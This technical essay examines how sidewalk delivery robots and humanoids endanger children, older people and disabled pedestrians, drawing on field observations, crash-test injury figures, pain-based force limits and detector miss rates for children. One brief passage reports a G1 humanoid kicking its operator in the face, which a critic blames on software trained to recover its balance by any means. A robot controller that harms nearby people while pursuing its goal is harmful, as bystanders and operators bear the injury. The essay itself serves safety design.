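If a wheel is resting on someone's foot, freeing the foot comes before all of these. A crosswalk also needs an exception, because a robot that waits there for children to lose interest keeps them in the road. There, an operator should take over at once, talk to the group, and drive the robot away slowly once everyone is clear.

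The second rule lets a child who enjoys stopping the robot keep it there all afternoon, so the pizza arrives cold. That is a loss for the company and its customer, who chose to use the robot, whereas moving off through a group of children would put the children at risk when they had made no such choice.

The third rule works only for robots that stay upright without power. The robots in Osaka, Kyoto and Pittsburgh all had wheels, but a two-legged humanoid may collapse if its motors switch off. A Unitree G1 weighs about three times as much as a two-year-old, so cutting power while a toddler is hugging its leg could be the worst response. The robot would have to hold a stable stance, or lower itself once the child had let go. Four-legged robots fall less easily, but their leg joints can trap small fingers. Results from wheeled robots are of very little help with either problem.

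### Who gives way

Most bystanders walk around a robot rather than block it or play with it, and robots seldom make way for them. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked alongside delivery robots for a week in each of two districts of Seoul. People consistently gave way, as they did around the Starship robots in England, while the robots rarely moved aside. The robots cleared their path with a car horn or a recorded woman's voice asking people to let them through.

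One district, in the city center, has about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day. People there walked fast, often while talking on the phone, and few looked down at the knee-high robot. They often nearly collided with it or sidestepped it at the last moment. In the other district, a quieter area on the edge of the city, people strolled and sometimes stopped to watch the robot.

During an hour of observation for Mineta Transportation Institute's *Robots Among Us* (2022), people went around robots far more often than robots went around people. When a robot stopped, people often stopped too, looked at its front, and then edged past or changed direction. A stopped robot is therefore not always easy to pass, because people may be waiting to see what it will do.

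Cameras recorded 498 pedestrians passing two large cleaning robots in an underpass in Ulm, Germany, in August 2023. Slightly more than half changed their path, nearly all of them while still over 1.2 m away. For the taller robot, which was about 1.5 m high, 64% of people changed course, compared with 48% for the smaller one. About 9% never looked at the robot. Among the 38 people using a phone, a small sample, 29% did not look, but the share who changed their path did not differ significantly from that of other people.

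These percentages are rough. Two observers who independently scored part of the video agreed only modestly on who had looked at the robot, and the analysis left out anyone who turned off through a side exit, including anyone who did so to avoid the robot. Still, enough people failed to look that a robot should yield after one recorded request to pass, and its ability to stop in time should never depend on that request.

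Giving way to a robot can put a person in danger. In Pittsburgh, a woman with two barking dogs stepped into the street to keep them away from a robot, and a cyclist had to swerve around her. The robot had not touched anyone or broken any obvious rule. On a narrow sidewalk, a person with a stroller could end up in the road simply for lack of room to pass.

A rule that a robot must never force a person off the curb needs a measurement. For example, a robot could enter a stretch of sidewalk only if an oncoming person would have at least 1.2 m of clear width beside it, and otherwise wait at the nearest wide spot. Testers could then review the robot's video and count every time someone stepped into the road within 5 m of it. They would count the dog owner too, since she might have had time to calm the dogs if the robot had stopped farther away.

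This rule would slow deliveries badly in a place like central Seoul, where a robot that always yields may hardly move. The operator could avoid the busiest hours or use another route.

Cyclists need separate treatment because they arrive faster than pedestrians and cannot sidestep. According to NAU's *Got robot delivery?*, researchers at Northern Arizona University set up cameras at ten sites and looked for conflicts over one week. They measured the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it, along with swerves and sudden stops. Weinberg and colleagues described several encounters as moderate to severe and found the problem slightly worse for cyclists than for pedestrians. A robot that pulls aside for someone on foot should therefore check the bicycle path before entering it.

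### Novelty, place and the hours of observation

People may behave differently once they are used to a robot, which is partly why Cheon and Shin chose two districts where robots had already been running for more than a year. In the center, almost nobody stopped to look any more. But people in both districts still touched the robots freely and played with their antennas, and in the quieter district they opened the food compartments of parked robots. A company should not assume that people will leave its robots alone once they are used to them.

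The two districts had different robots, companies and crowds, so the comparison cannot show which of these made people stop and look. The robots ran on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m., when most schoolchildren are in class for much of the time. The two weeks of fieldwork therefore provide little evidence of how people behave around the robots on a Saturday afternoon or during the walk home from school.

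Pittsburgh was an easy test for the robots. The city favored areas with wide sidewalks, many routes had few pedestrians, and the robots did not operate in heavy rain and snow. Only nine deliveries were real orders from residents, and about 1,400 were simulated to create encounters. Weinberg and colleagues saw no collisions or near-collisions in 25 hours of observation, but the trial's six months of records list 17 incidents, including a collision with a seated café customer and another with a vehicle. In seven of the incidents, people kicked a robot, and in three more they flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. A short observation period can describe common behavior well but miss the events that hurt someone.

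Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, recorded whether pedestrians veered, stopped or changed speed, but the sample was small, with only 25 encounters in West Hollywood. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024) uses videos posted online, which cover many more places. But people tend to film a robot when it does something funny or strange, so these videos are better for identifying types of behavior than for measuring how often each occurs.

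Some researchers create unusual events themselves. *Incidental encounters with robots* (2022), a field study of more than 300 outdoor encounters between robots and people who happened to be nearby, used breaching experiments, in which researchers break an unspoken social rule to see how people respond. In Delft, the Netherlands, another team set up a robot to ignore everyone, so people had to move out of its way.

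### Older and disabled people

Someone who moves slowly, sees poorly or uses a wheelchair is less able to compensate for a robot's mistakes. Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw people with canes, wheelchairs or other aids near the Pittsburgh robots, but they interviewed a wheelchair user who had just encountered a robot in a crosswalk. She liked its face and rated its safety five out of five because it stopped when something was in its way and waited for the other party to move.

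Her answer supports a simple stop-and-wait rule, since she could predict the robot after a brief encounter. But she and her caretaker had stopped in the middle of the crosswalk to see whether the robot would cross. Anyone who needs most of the green light to cross does not have time to stop. A robot should let people already in the crosswalk finish before it enters, and it should wait well to the side of the curb ramp. Otherwise it would repeat the blockage that Emily Ackerman reported in the same city in 2019.

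Pittsburgh allowed up to an hour to remove an electric scooter blocking a sidewalk. At public meetings, the City-County Task Force on Disabilities argued that this was far too long. The same objection applies to a broken-down delivery robot. Many passersby could lift a 15 kg Kiwibot out of the way, but a person in a wheelchair probably could not, and hardly anyone could move a 190 kg security robot. A specification should therefore set a deadline, in minutes, for clearing the path, and heavy robots should have a way for staff or emergency crews to release the wheels and push them.

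A blind pedestrian can learn from the polite recording used in Seoul that a robot is near, but not how wide it is or on which side it will pass. The recording also includes a request to move, which plays whether or not the space beside the person is clear. A deaf pedestrian may not notice it at all. It is safer for the robot to stop, make a quiet sound that people can locate, and stay still while the person passes on whichever side they choose. Staying still is more important around guide dogs and white canes, because a cane can slide under a robot or catch in a wheel that starts turning too soon.

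Weinberg and colleagues did not do direct research with disabled people, and they recommend that future trials involve them in both the research and the design. Watching from a café table cannot replace this, because someone who found the robots frightening, or had once met one on a ramp, may have started taking another street, where observers on the robot's route would not see them.

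## What a collision does to a child, an adult and an older person

The speed limits in the earlier example rules were placeholders. To choose real ones, a designer has to know how badly a robot hurts someone at a given speed. The severity of the injury depends on which part of the body the robot strikes, how hard its surface is and whether the person falls. Much of the direct evidence comes from one series of 19 crash tests with two dummies.

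### The crash tests

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled mobility device into dummies at a Swiss car-testing center. The device weighed 60 kg empty, within the range of today's delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kg with an adult dummy riding on it. The child dummy represented a three-year-old (15 kg, 1.05 m tall) and the adult dummy a man of average build (81.5 kg). A flat nylon plate on the front of the device struck the child dummy's head, chest or lower leg, or the adult dummy's shin. The head and leg tests used only the 133 kg version.

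| Speed | Child's head: HIC15 | Child's head: peak acceleration | Child's chest: chance of AIS3+ (60 kg / 133 kg) | Adult's shin: chance of AIS2+ | Child's head hitting the ground afterwards: HIC15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | 30 g | 0.4% / 0.5% | 8% | 971 to 1,532 |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | 62 g | 1.1% / 1.6% | 15% | 404 to 1,718 |
| 3.1 m/s | 549 | 194 g | 32% / 51% | 22% to 33% | 44 to 6,297 |

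The speeds are closing speeds. A robot moving at 1.6 m/s and a child running toward it at 1.5 m/s collide at 3.1 m/s.

HIC15, the Head Injury Criterion, combines how hard the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

HIC15 = max { (t₂ − t₁) · [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a dt ]^2.5 }

Here a is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity (g), and the integral runs from t₁ to t₂. The calculation tries every time window of up to 15 milliseconds and keeps the highest score. A head that accelerates at a steady 100 g for 10 ms scores 1,000, while 50 g for the same time scores only about 177. Speed therefore has a large effect on the score, which rises twelvefold between the second and third rows of the table as the speed roughly doubles.

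Statistical curves then turn the score into a chance of injury. The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable), and AIS3+ means serious or worse. On the curve that Paez-Granados and Billard used, scores of 10 and 44 give almost no chance of a serious head injury, and 549 gives a 14% chance. These percentages are rough. Europe's car safety rating program gives a child a 5% chance at a score of 500, while their curve gives 12% at 513. Their curve comes from adult data scaled to a child, because there are few measurements from injured children.

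The chest results are even less certain. At 3.1 m/s, the plate pushed the child's chest in by 23 mm with the lighter device and 28 mm with the heavier one, which gives the 32% and 51% in the table. A second test of the heavier device, at 3.2 m/s, gave 40%, so one test can easily be off by ten percentage points. The choice of injury-risk curve matters more. The percentages above come from data on airbag impacts. In reference values from seat-belt tests, a 20% chance of serious injury corresponds to 33 mm, which none of the tests reached. The same 28 mm could therefore mean a 51% chance of serious injury or less than 20%. Either would be far too high for a collision that a delivery company expects to happen occasionally.

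When the device hit the child's head at 3.1 m/s, neck tension reached 1.42 kN, below the reference value of 1.55 kN for a 20% chance of serious injury. Other neck figures are hard to interpret because all four values at 1.5 m/s appear in both the robot impact table and the ground impact table.

An adult is more likely to be hit on the shin. The main danger is a broken shinbone, which counts as a moderate injury (AIS2+), and the chance was already 8% at 1.0 m/s. No dummy represented an older person, but a separate formula, based only on the compression force in the bone, gives a fracture risk at 3.1 m/s of 1.9% for men under 40 and 5.5% for women over 70. The formula leaves out bending, so the ratio of nearly three to one is more useful than either percentage.

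### Falling to the ground

Every impact knocked the dummy over, and the ground usually did more damage to the head than the robot did. At 1.0 m/s, the robot's direct blow to the child dummy's head had a head injury score of 10, but the head's impact with the concrete scored 971 to 1,532 in the four child tests at that speed. In 7 of the 14 child tests, the ground impact carried a more than 50% chance of serious head injury.

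Slowing the device from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s did not improve these scores, because most of the head's speed comes from gravity. Even if the fall starts gently, a head that drops 0.9 m reaches 4.2 m/s, which is faster than any of the robot impacts.

A fast robot can still make a fall worse. The three highest scores, all above 6,000, followed chest impacts at 3.1 or 3.2 m/s that threw the child dummy forward. The lowest score, 44, came from a leg impact at 3.1 m/s. In fast leg impacts, the dummy folded onto the device and lost speed before it reached the ground.

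The adult dummy's three recorded falls scored 248, 3,065 and 101 as the speed increased, so how it landed mattered more than the speed. *Impact of Vehicle Steering Strategy on the Severity of Pedestrian Head Injury* reports the same pattern for people hit by cars, whose heads are cushioned if they land torso first.

A dummy cannot step back, grab a railing or put out its hands, so the tests show what injuries a fall can cause but not how often a bump causes a fall. A healthy adult bumped at 1 m/s will usually stay upright, but a toddler or an 80-year-old with a walker may fall. The older person may also break a hip, which these tests did not measure. A low speed limit makes the blow milder but does not make a collision safe for people with poor balance, so the robot has to avoid touching them.

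### Concussion at 0.15 m/s

Paez-Granados and Billard also built a computer model of head impacts, which predicts concussion in small children at a robot speed of 0.15 m/s, slower than a crawling baby. This seems to contradict the crash tests, in which the dummies showed almost no risk of serious head injury at 1.5 m/s.

The two results use different speeds. The model's figure is the robot's own speed, and it assumes that the pedestrian is walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, so they collide at 1.65 m/s. The results also describe different injuries. The model counts a concussion once the head's acceleration exceeds 62 g, and the dummy's head reached 61.6 g in the test at 1.5 m/s. That is just short of a concussion by the model's threshold, but a concussion usually ranks below AIS3, so it barely shows in a table of serious injuries.

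The 62 g threshold is uncertain by 29 g either way, so some children could suffer a concussion at 33 g, only slightly above the 30 g measured at 1.0 m/s. The model does not resolve this uncertainty, because its makers fitted its two adjustable parameters to just three head impacts.

Anyone who takes a speed limit from this work needs to check whether it refers to the robot's speed or the closing speed. The model gives a 5% chance of skull fracture in a child at a robot speed of 1.4 m/s, or a closing speed of about 3 m/s. It gives a 50% chance of serious head injury at 2.24 m/s (5 mph), the limit that Serve and Coco give for Chicago. The estimate assumes a hard nylon surface, a direct hit to the head and a child approaching at an adult's walking pace. A knee-high robot would probably hit a standing toddler in the legs or chest instead, but it could hit the head of a child crouching over a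 toy.

A parked robot can also hurt someone, because the force of the blow depends on closing speed. A child who runs into it at 2 m/s is hit as hard as a standing child would be by a robot moving at 2 m/s. Limiting the robot's speed can't prevent this, but a softer surface can help.

### When the robot's mass matters

A 200 kg robot that hits a child's head is only slightly more dangerous than a 20 kg one moving at the same speed. In the usual model, described in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a robot of mass m₁ moving at speed v hits a body part of mass m₂ that is free to move, and a spring between them represents the soft tissue.

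1. At the moment of greatest compression, both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is m₁v/(m₁ + m₂).
2. The robot started with energy ½m₁v². Subtracting the energy of the two masses moving together leaves the energy that goes into compressing the tissue.
3. That energy is ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) is called the reduced mass.

The child dummy's head weighs 2.7 kg. In a collision with a 20 kg robot, the reduced mass is 2.38 kg. It rises to 2.58 kg with a 60 kg robot and 2.66 kg with a 190 kg Knightscope K5. It cannot exceed 2.7 kg, because a light head moves out of the way before a heavy robot can transfer much of its energy. If the contact behaves like a simple spring, peak force grows with the square root of the reduced mass, so a 20 kg robot already produces 94% of the peak force of a 200 kg one. Paez-Granados and Billard's more detailed simulation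 also gives 94%.

The energy of a head impact keeps rising with the robot's speed but levels off as its mass increases. For a 60 kg robot, the energy is about 2.9 J at 1.5 m/s and 12.4 J at 3.1 m/s. Halving the closing speed lowers it by 75%, while reducing the robot's mass from 60 to 20 kg lowers it by only 8%. Mass starts to make a clear difference below about 10 kg, which is lighter than most robots in public places.

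This holds only for a head that can move freely. If a robot pins a child's head against a wall, the tissue may have to absorb all of the robot's energy. At 1.5 m/s a 60 kg robot carries 67.5 J, about 23 times the energy of the free impact, and the robot's energy rises in direct proportion to its mass. The motors may also keep pushing.

A robot's mass also affects how fast a person moves after it hits their body. If a 15 kg child and the robot move together after the collision, a 20 kg robot leaves the child moving at 57% of the robot's original speed, and the K5 at 93%. A heavier robot also does more harm if it rolls over a foot, and it may be harder to stop.

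### Soft covers

Paez-Granados and Billard simulated a 120 kg robot with shells made of different materials. Compared with nylon, carbon fiber made the injury about 15% worse, and polyethylene, a more flexible plastic, reduced it by 29%. EPDM, a rubber used on playgrounds, cut the head's peak acceleration by up to 82% and its head injury criterion (HIC) by up to 93%.

The rubber result is probably too good. The model doesn't include the cover's thickness, so the simulated rubber can never be squeezed flat against the hard shell beneath it.

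Park, Haddadin and colleagues did include the cover's thickness in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*. They modeled a 10 kg robot part with a tightly curved surface hitting an adult's forehead at 2 m/s. A 10 mm layer of the right foam prevented cuts but not bruises, and about 14 mm prevented both. The best stiffness was close to 27 MPa, similar to polystyrene foam. Covers softer than about 10 MPa cushioned the impact at first, but then compressed completely, and the stress on the skin jumped. The playground rubber in the other simulation has a stiffness of 6.7 MPa, so a thin layer on a sharp corner could fail this way. A broad, flat front spreads the load and can use a softer material.

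If a cover behaves like a spring and the robot is much heavier than a child's head, the cover has to compress by v²/a to keep the head's peak acceleration down to a in a collision at speed v. For 62 g at 3.1 m/s, this simple estimate gives 16 mm. Park and colleagues assume that a soft layer can use only 80% of its thickness, so the cover would need to be about 20 mm thick. That is practical on a delivery robot, provided that the cover also protects the corners and any brackets at the height of a child's head.

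A specification should state the cover's thickness and the maximum acceleration allowed in a collision, because "soft exterior" could describe a few millimeters of foam. A cover makes the robot's impact milder, but it doesn't protect a child who then falls and hits the concrete.

### Limits based on pain

Factory robots that work next to people follow the stricter principle that contact should not go beyond the onset of pain. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, lists maximum forces and pressures for 29 places on the body. ISO (2025) has incorporated most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. The contact limits are now in Annex M, which is informative, meaning it offers guidance. Zanella and colleagues confirm that the limits have not changed.

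The spring model turns a force limit into a speed limit. Tissue of stiffness k under the maximum force F stores energy F²/2k. Setting this equal to the collision energy ½μv² gives

v_max = F / √(μk)

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) proposes a limit of 150 N for a blunt blow to the forehead. At an illustrative stiffness of 150 N/mm, a 60 kg robot could hit an adult's 4.5 kg head at up to 0.19 m/s without exceeding this limit. That is about a tenth of a delivery robot's normal speed.

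Putting a child's 2.7 kg head into the same formula raises the permitted speed to 0.24 m/s, because a lighter head moves away more easily and so the force stays lower. But 150 N accelerates the child's head at 5.7 g and the adult's at 3.4 g. A force limit measured on adults therefore cannot be adapted to children by changing the mass. Children need a lower force limit, a separate limit on acceleration, or both.

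If the head is trapped, the formula has to use the robot's full mass. With the 110 N that Behrens and colleagues propose for pinching the forehead, the permitted speed falls to about 4 cm/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for sustained contact but does not switch to the robot's full mass.

The limits come from tests on healthy adults. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 100 of them until it began to hurt, and ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice the resulting limits for brief impacts. Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers aged 16 to 67 and excluded anyone whose health could cause complications. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues,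 2024) tested 37 men aged 19 to 32 and excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure and many other conditions common in old age.

Even such volunteers can feel pain at forces within the limits. Behrens and colleagues set their limits at the 75th percentile, the force at which three-quarters of people would feel some pain. The average pain threshold for a blunt blow to the forehead was 117 N, below the proposed limit, and thresholds varied greatly from person to person.

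For a healthy worker this may be acceptable, since pain starts well before injury. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, pain began at average forces of about 24 to 107 N, depending on the part of the body, and the most the men could bear ranged from 90 to 430 N. Nobody has shown that frail people have the same margin. Thin skin can tear and weak bones can break under loads that a 25-year-old finds only unpleasant. A worker who feels pain can also pull away and press a stop button, but a toddler may not do either.

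Pain limits also don't account for loss of balance. Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 110 N for a blunt impact to the breastbone. If a robot pushed with that force for a tenth of a second, an 81.5 kg adult would gain 0.13 m/s, which is easy to correct with a small step. A 15 kg child would gain 0.73 m/s and could well fall over. The child could then injure their head on the ground, even though the contact complied with the limit.

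The scope of the ISO standard excludes service robots that the public can approach and hazards that arise when "the public or non-working adults have access". Its limits can still serve as an upper bound, since a robot that hurts a healthy adult on contact is certainly not gentle enough for a child.

Engineers have begun to measure contact forces on robots for public places. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), testers drove a cleaning robot at a target speed of 0.3 m/s into devices that imitate the springiness of the human body. The energy was about 1% of that in the fastest crash tests. A blow to the head at that speed is unlikely to be serious, but the devices cannot show whether a person would have fallen.

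### Humanoids that fall or kick

Lowering a humanoid's walking speed leaves much of the danger in place, because the robot can fall on someone even after it has stopped walking. A 35 kg Unitree G1 walking at 2 m/s has 70 J of kinetic energy. If it topples and its center of mass drops by 0.6 m, it releases about 200 J. A child underneath would also be trapped between the robot and the ground, which is when the robot's mass matters most.

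*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 hazardous events involving humanoids from research papers, company reports and online videos. In 18 of them (14%) the robot fell onto a person, and in 10 (8%) a swinging leg made contact. These shares don't measure how often such events happen per hour of operation, and the setting was industrial work, not streets or parks. In the typical fall that Wen describes, a foot slips, the upper body jerks and the center of mass shifts sideways, all within about 1.2 seconds. An alert adult might step back in that time, but a toddler almost certainly would not.

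A robot can also injure someone who tries to steady it. Futurism reported in February 2026 that a G1 had kicked a man in the nose, causing it to bleed. The man, apparently the robot's operator, had tried to stop it from tipping over. Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for a rival manufacturer, blamed software trained to get the robot back on its feet by any means.

A kick from a humanoid can do more damage than the robot's weight suggests. Suppose the moving part of the leg acts like a 3 kg mass traveling at 5 m/s. If it hit a child's head, the collision energy would be about 18 J, more than in the crash test at 3.1 m/s. A humanoid should therefore not move its legs quickly to regain its balance when someone is within reach of them. But it may then fall, possibly onto the same person.

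Padding can help, although the published evidence concerns damage to the robot. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that, in repeated falls by a PM01 humanoid, soft protectors reduced the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 MPa of pressure from 675 to 143 cm². Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 1.8 MPa for an impact on the forehead, so a surface that stays below 10 MPa could still badly injure a person. Keeping people at a distance is more dependable. A falling G1 can land on anyone within about 1.3 m, or farther away if it stumbles forward first.

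## Detecting small, low and unusual-looking people

A robot can keep its distance from a child only if its sensors detect that something is there. Robots often combine a safety-rated laser scanner, which can stop the robot without identifying what is in the way, with a camera whose trained software can tell a person from a trash can. Either sensor can miss someone the other would detect, and sometimes both miss the same child.

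### From sensor to decision

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam in a flat plane and times the reflections to measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. Builders of mobile robots commonly mount it about 20 cm above the floor. When anything enters a programmed zone, the scanner cuts the signal that lets the motors run, so no software has to decide whether it is a person or an object. These scanners typically reach level d on the a-to-e scale of ISO 13849-1, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

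That figure covers faults in the scanner, but not people it misses because they are outside its plane. A two-year-old lying flat is only about 12 to 15 cm deep from back to chest, so a beam at 20 cm can pass over the child even when the scanner is working correctly. Engineers can mount the scanner lower, but then curbs, slopes and rough paving cause false stops.

A camera covers far more of the body. A trained detector draws boxes around likely people in the image and gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards boxes that score below a threshold. In tests, a person usually counts as found if a box overlaps the correct one by more than half, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The miss rate is

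miss rate = people missed / (people found + people missed)

A detector's confidence threshold strongly affects how many people it misses. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues tested eight detectors on street images. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the miss rate from 7% to 61% for ALFNet and from 1% to 11% for Cascade R-CNN. A low threshold finds more people but also makes the robot brake for other objects, such as mailboxes. Camera detectors usually have no safety rating, partly because their failures depend on what is in the picture, and nobody can list every possible picture in advance.

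Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, describe a complete system on a four-legged Spot:

1. A detector finds people in the camera image, and tracking software follows them from frame to frame.
2. The robot projects its lidar points onto the image, filters out the background inside each person's box and averages the remaining points to get a distance.
3. It marks every lidar obstacle on a floor map and adds the places where each detected person may go next.
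4. It plans several paths through the free space, and a fast controller adjusts its speed and direction to avoid people.

If step 1 misses a child, the lidar may still put the child on the map in step 3, but as an obstacle that is not expected to move. The robot will not plan a path through the child, but it may pass as close as it would to a lamppost, which is safe only while the child stands still.

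### Where people get lost

The table assumes a scanner 20 cm above the ground and a forward-facing camera. The entries follow from the geometry, not from tests.

| Person | Laser scanner | Camera detector |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling toddler | Registers arms and thighs as an object | Outline differs from that of an upright pedestrian |
| Small child lying flat | Beam may pass over the body | Low, wide shape that is rare in street images |
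| Child bending toward the robot | Measures to the shins, though the head may be 30 cm closer | Curled posture; head may hide the legs |
| 90 cm child behind a 60 cm planter | Registers only the planter | Head and shoulders at most |
| Wheelchair user | Measures to wheels and shins, though the toes may be closer | Wheels and frame cover part of the legs |

A planter that hides two-thirds of a child hides only about a third of an adult. A camera mounted below the planter's rim may not capture the child at all. Better software cannot detect a child who is not in the image, so the robot has to treat the hidden space as if someone could step out of it.

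Partial cover also causes misses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, with labels showing which joints were hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 points higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 points higher for an eye, ear or the nose. These effects overlap, because an object that hides someone's ankle often hides the knee too. Still, low walls, planters and parked cars hide the lower body, which these detectors seem to rely on most.

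The detectors' miss rate was also 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent. A pedestrian waiting at a curb is therefore harder for these detectors to find than one who is walking.

### How often detectors miss children

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), Brandão labeled the people in a standard set of street photographs as children or adults and compared the results of 33 detection methods. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults. On average, their miss rate for children was 7 percentage points higher, or 1.4 times as high. The paper gives this gap as 0.07 percentage points, but the ratio shows that 0.07 must be a fraction. Only about 40 of the 589 people (7%) were children, and most of the methods predate modern neural networks.

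*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test, with eight neural-network detectors and four sets of images taken from vehicles. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The paper calls the rate for children "20.14% higher", but this is also a difference in percentage points, and the relative difference is 85%. Children had a significantly higher miss rate than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

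A detector specification should limit the miss rate for children directly, because limiting only the gap between the miss rates for children and adults would favor a detector that is equally bad for everyone. Cascade R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 27% of children, while CSP missed 38% of adults and 50% of children. CSP has the smaller gap, but Cascade R-CNN is the better choice for children because it misses about half as many of them.

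At night, the average miss rate for children rose from 41% to 63%. Only 71 of the 591 labeled children appeared in night images, so the 63% figure is rough.

These are misses in single images, and a robot takes many images every second. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so if the software misses a child crouching in a dark coat, it will probably keep missing the child until the child moves or the robot gets closer. If each miss were independent, a child whom the software misses 44% of the time would go unnoticed in five consecutive images only 1.6% of the time.

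### Whether body size explains the gap

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children are small and take up fewer pixels. They found that the bounding boxes of children and of missed people have similar size distributions, and none is taller than 400 pixels. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since distant adults also have small boxes. A proper test would compare detection rates for children and adults who are equally tall in the image.

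The distinction matters for sidewalk robots because they meet people at close range. A person's height in the image is roughly the focal length in pixels times the person's real height, divided by distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 90 cm child is 45 pixels tall at 20 m but 300 pixels tall at 3 m. If image size alone explained the gap, it should mostly disappear near the robot.

There are reasons to doubt that it would. Brandão points out that children also run, sit and bend down more than adults, and that detectors may have learned from images with few children in them. Children made up under 3% of the people Li and colleagues labeled. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, the effects of posture and hidden joints barely changed. They did not compare ages, but their result suggests that a bigger image doesn't solve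 the problem of unusual poses.

The two larger studies used road images, which rarely show a toddler sitting on the pavement a meter from the lens. Sidewalk robots have lower cameras and often newer software. The finding that detectors miss children more often probably applies to them too, but the 20-point figure may not. A robot company needs its own miss rates, measured at its robots' camera height and broken down by age, posture and distance.

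### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

None of the three studies labeled wheelchairs, walkers or canes, so they provide no miss rate for the people who use them. The results for hidden legs give some reason for concern, because a wheelchair's wheels, a blanket over the knees or the frame of a walker can cover the lower body. A seated person also has a different outline from most pedestrians in street images. But a wheelchair is large and distinctive, and a detector trained on enough examples might find its user more reliably than it finds someone on foot.

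Safety scanners can miss a white cane because it is little more than a centimeter thick, and they generally guarantee detection only of objects several times wider. The robot may therefore stop for the person's legs when the cane is already under its body. A company can test for this cheaply with a cane, a walker and a wheelchair. It should measure distance from the part nearest the robot, such as the cane's tip or the person's toes, not from the center of the body.

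### Recognizing children or treating everyone as a child

A designer can make the robot slow down for everybody or only when it recognizes a child. The second option saves time but fails if the software misses a child or misjudges their age.

A robot may correctly detect a person but not use that information when planning its path. *Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied OmniVLA, a model that turns camera images directly into movement. The researchers edited sidewalk scenes to replace pedestrians with objects in the same positions. The model's internal signals distinguished people from objects, but its planned paths did not. The model steered farther around whatever stood out more from the background, so a child in gray against a gray wall might get less room than a bright traffic cone.

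Extra training raised the share of scene pairs in which the model treated the person appropriately from 52.8% to 93%. Even then, it gave people only 4.5 cm more space than objects on average. An intermediate version scored 96% on telling people from objects but planned slightly more near-collisions than the original. Planned near-collisions fell, by 86%, only after the researchers also trained the model to anticipate collisions.

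Slowing down for everyone delays a robot only modestly away from crowds like those in central Seoul. A robot that travels at 1.5 m/s and slows to 0.5 m/s within 3 m of anyone loses about 2.2 seconds when it passes a pedestrian walking the other way at 1.3 m/s. Starship's robots met roughly 50 people per kilometer in early tests, which would add just under two minutes to an 11-minute kilometer.

Privacy is another reason to prefer the general rule. To recognize children, a robot needs software that estimates the age of everyone who walks by, and training that software requires images of children, which Brandão notes some countries may restrict. A robot that slows for everyone can rely more on lidar, which records shapes rather than faces. Its maker would still need images of children, taken with their parents' consent, to check how often the system fails to detect a child.

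A robot that slowed for every object within 3 m would crawl all day on most sidewalks, where a wall, tree or parked car is always that close. It therefore needs to exclude things that are certainly not people, such as walls and posts already on its map. The danger is then that it mistakes a child sitting against a wall for part of the wall. That seems much rarer than missing a child in a camera image, but the designer has to measure how often it happens.

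The safest combination is a speed limit around everyone that is low enough for a child, plus recognition software that can make the robot more cautious but never less. The robot can slow down earlier or wait if the software recognizes a child, and the basic limit still applies if the software misses the child.

### Models that judge the scene

Cues in a scene can sometimes suggest that a child is near before the child is visible. A careful driver would slow down near a school gate at closing time or when a ball rolls out between parked cars, but a detector that looks only for people would miss these cues. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, can use them to infer that children may be near. The robot's software could prompt the model to assess whether children are likely to appear, and lower the speed limit if the output is yes.

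Delay limits what a vision-language model can do. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) puts typical delays at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, while the controller that steers the robot needs to update about ten times a second or more. One lightweight model designed for speed processes about 1.5 images per second. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 3 m while waiting two seconds for the model's output. That hardly matters when the model is identifying a school gate, but a child chasing a ball may be in front of the robot before the output arrives.

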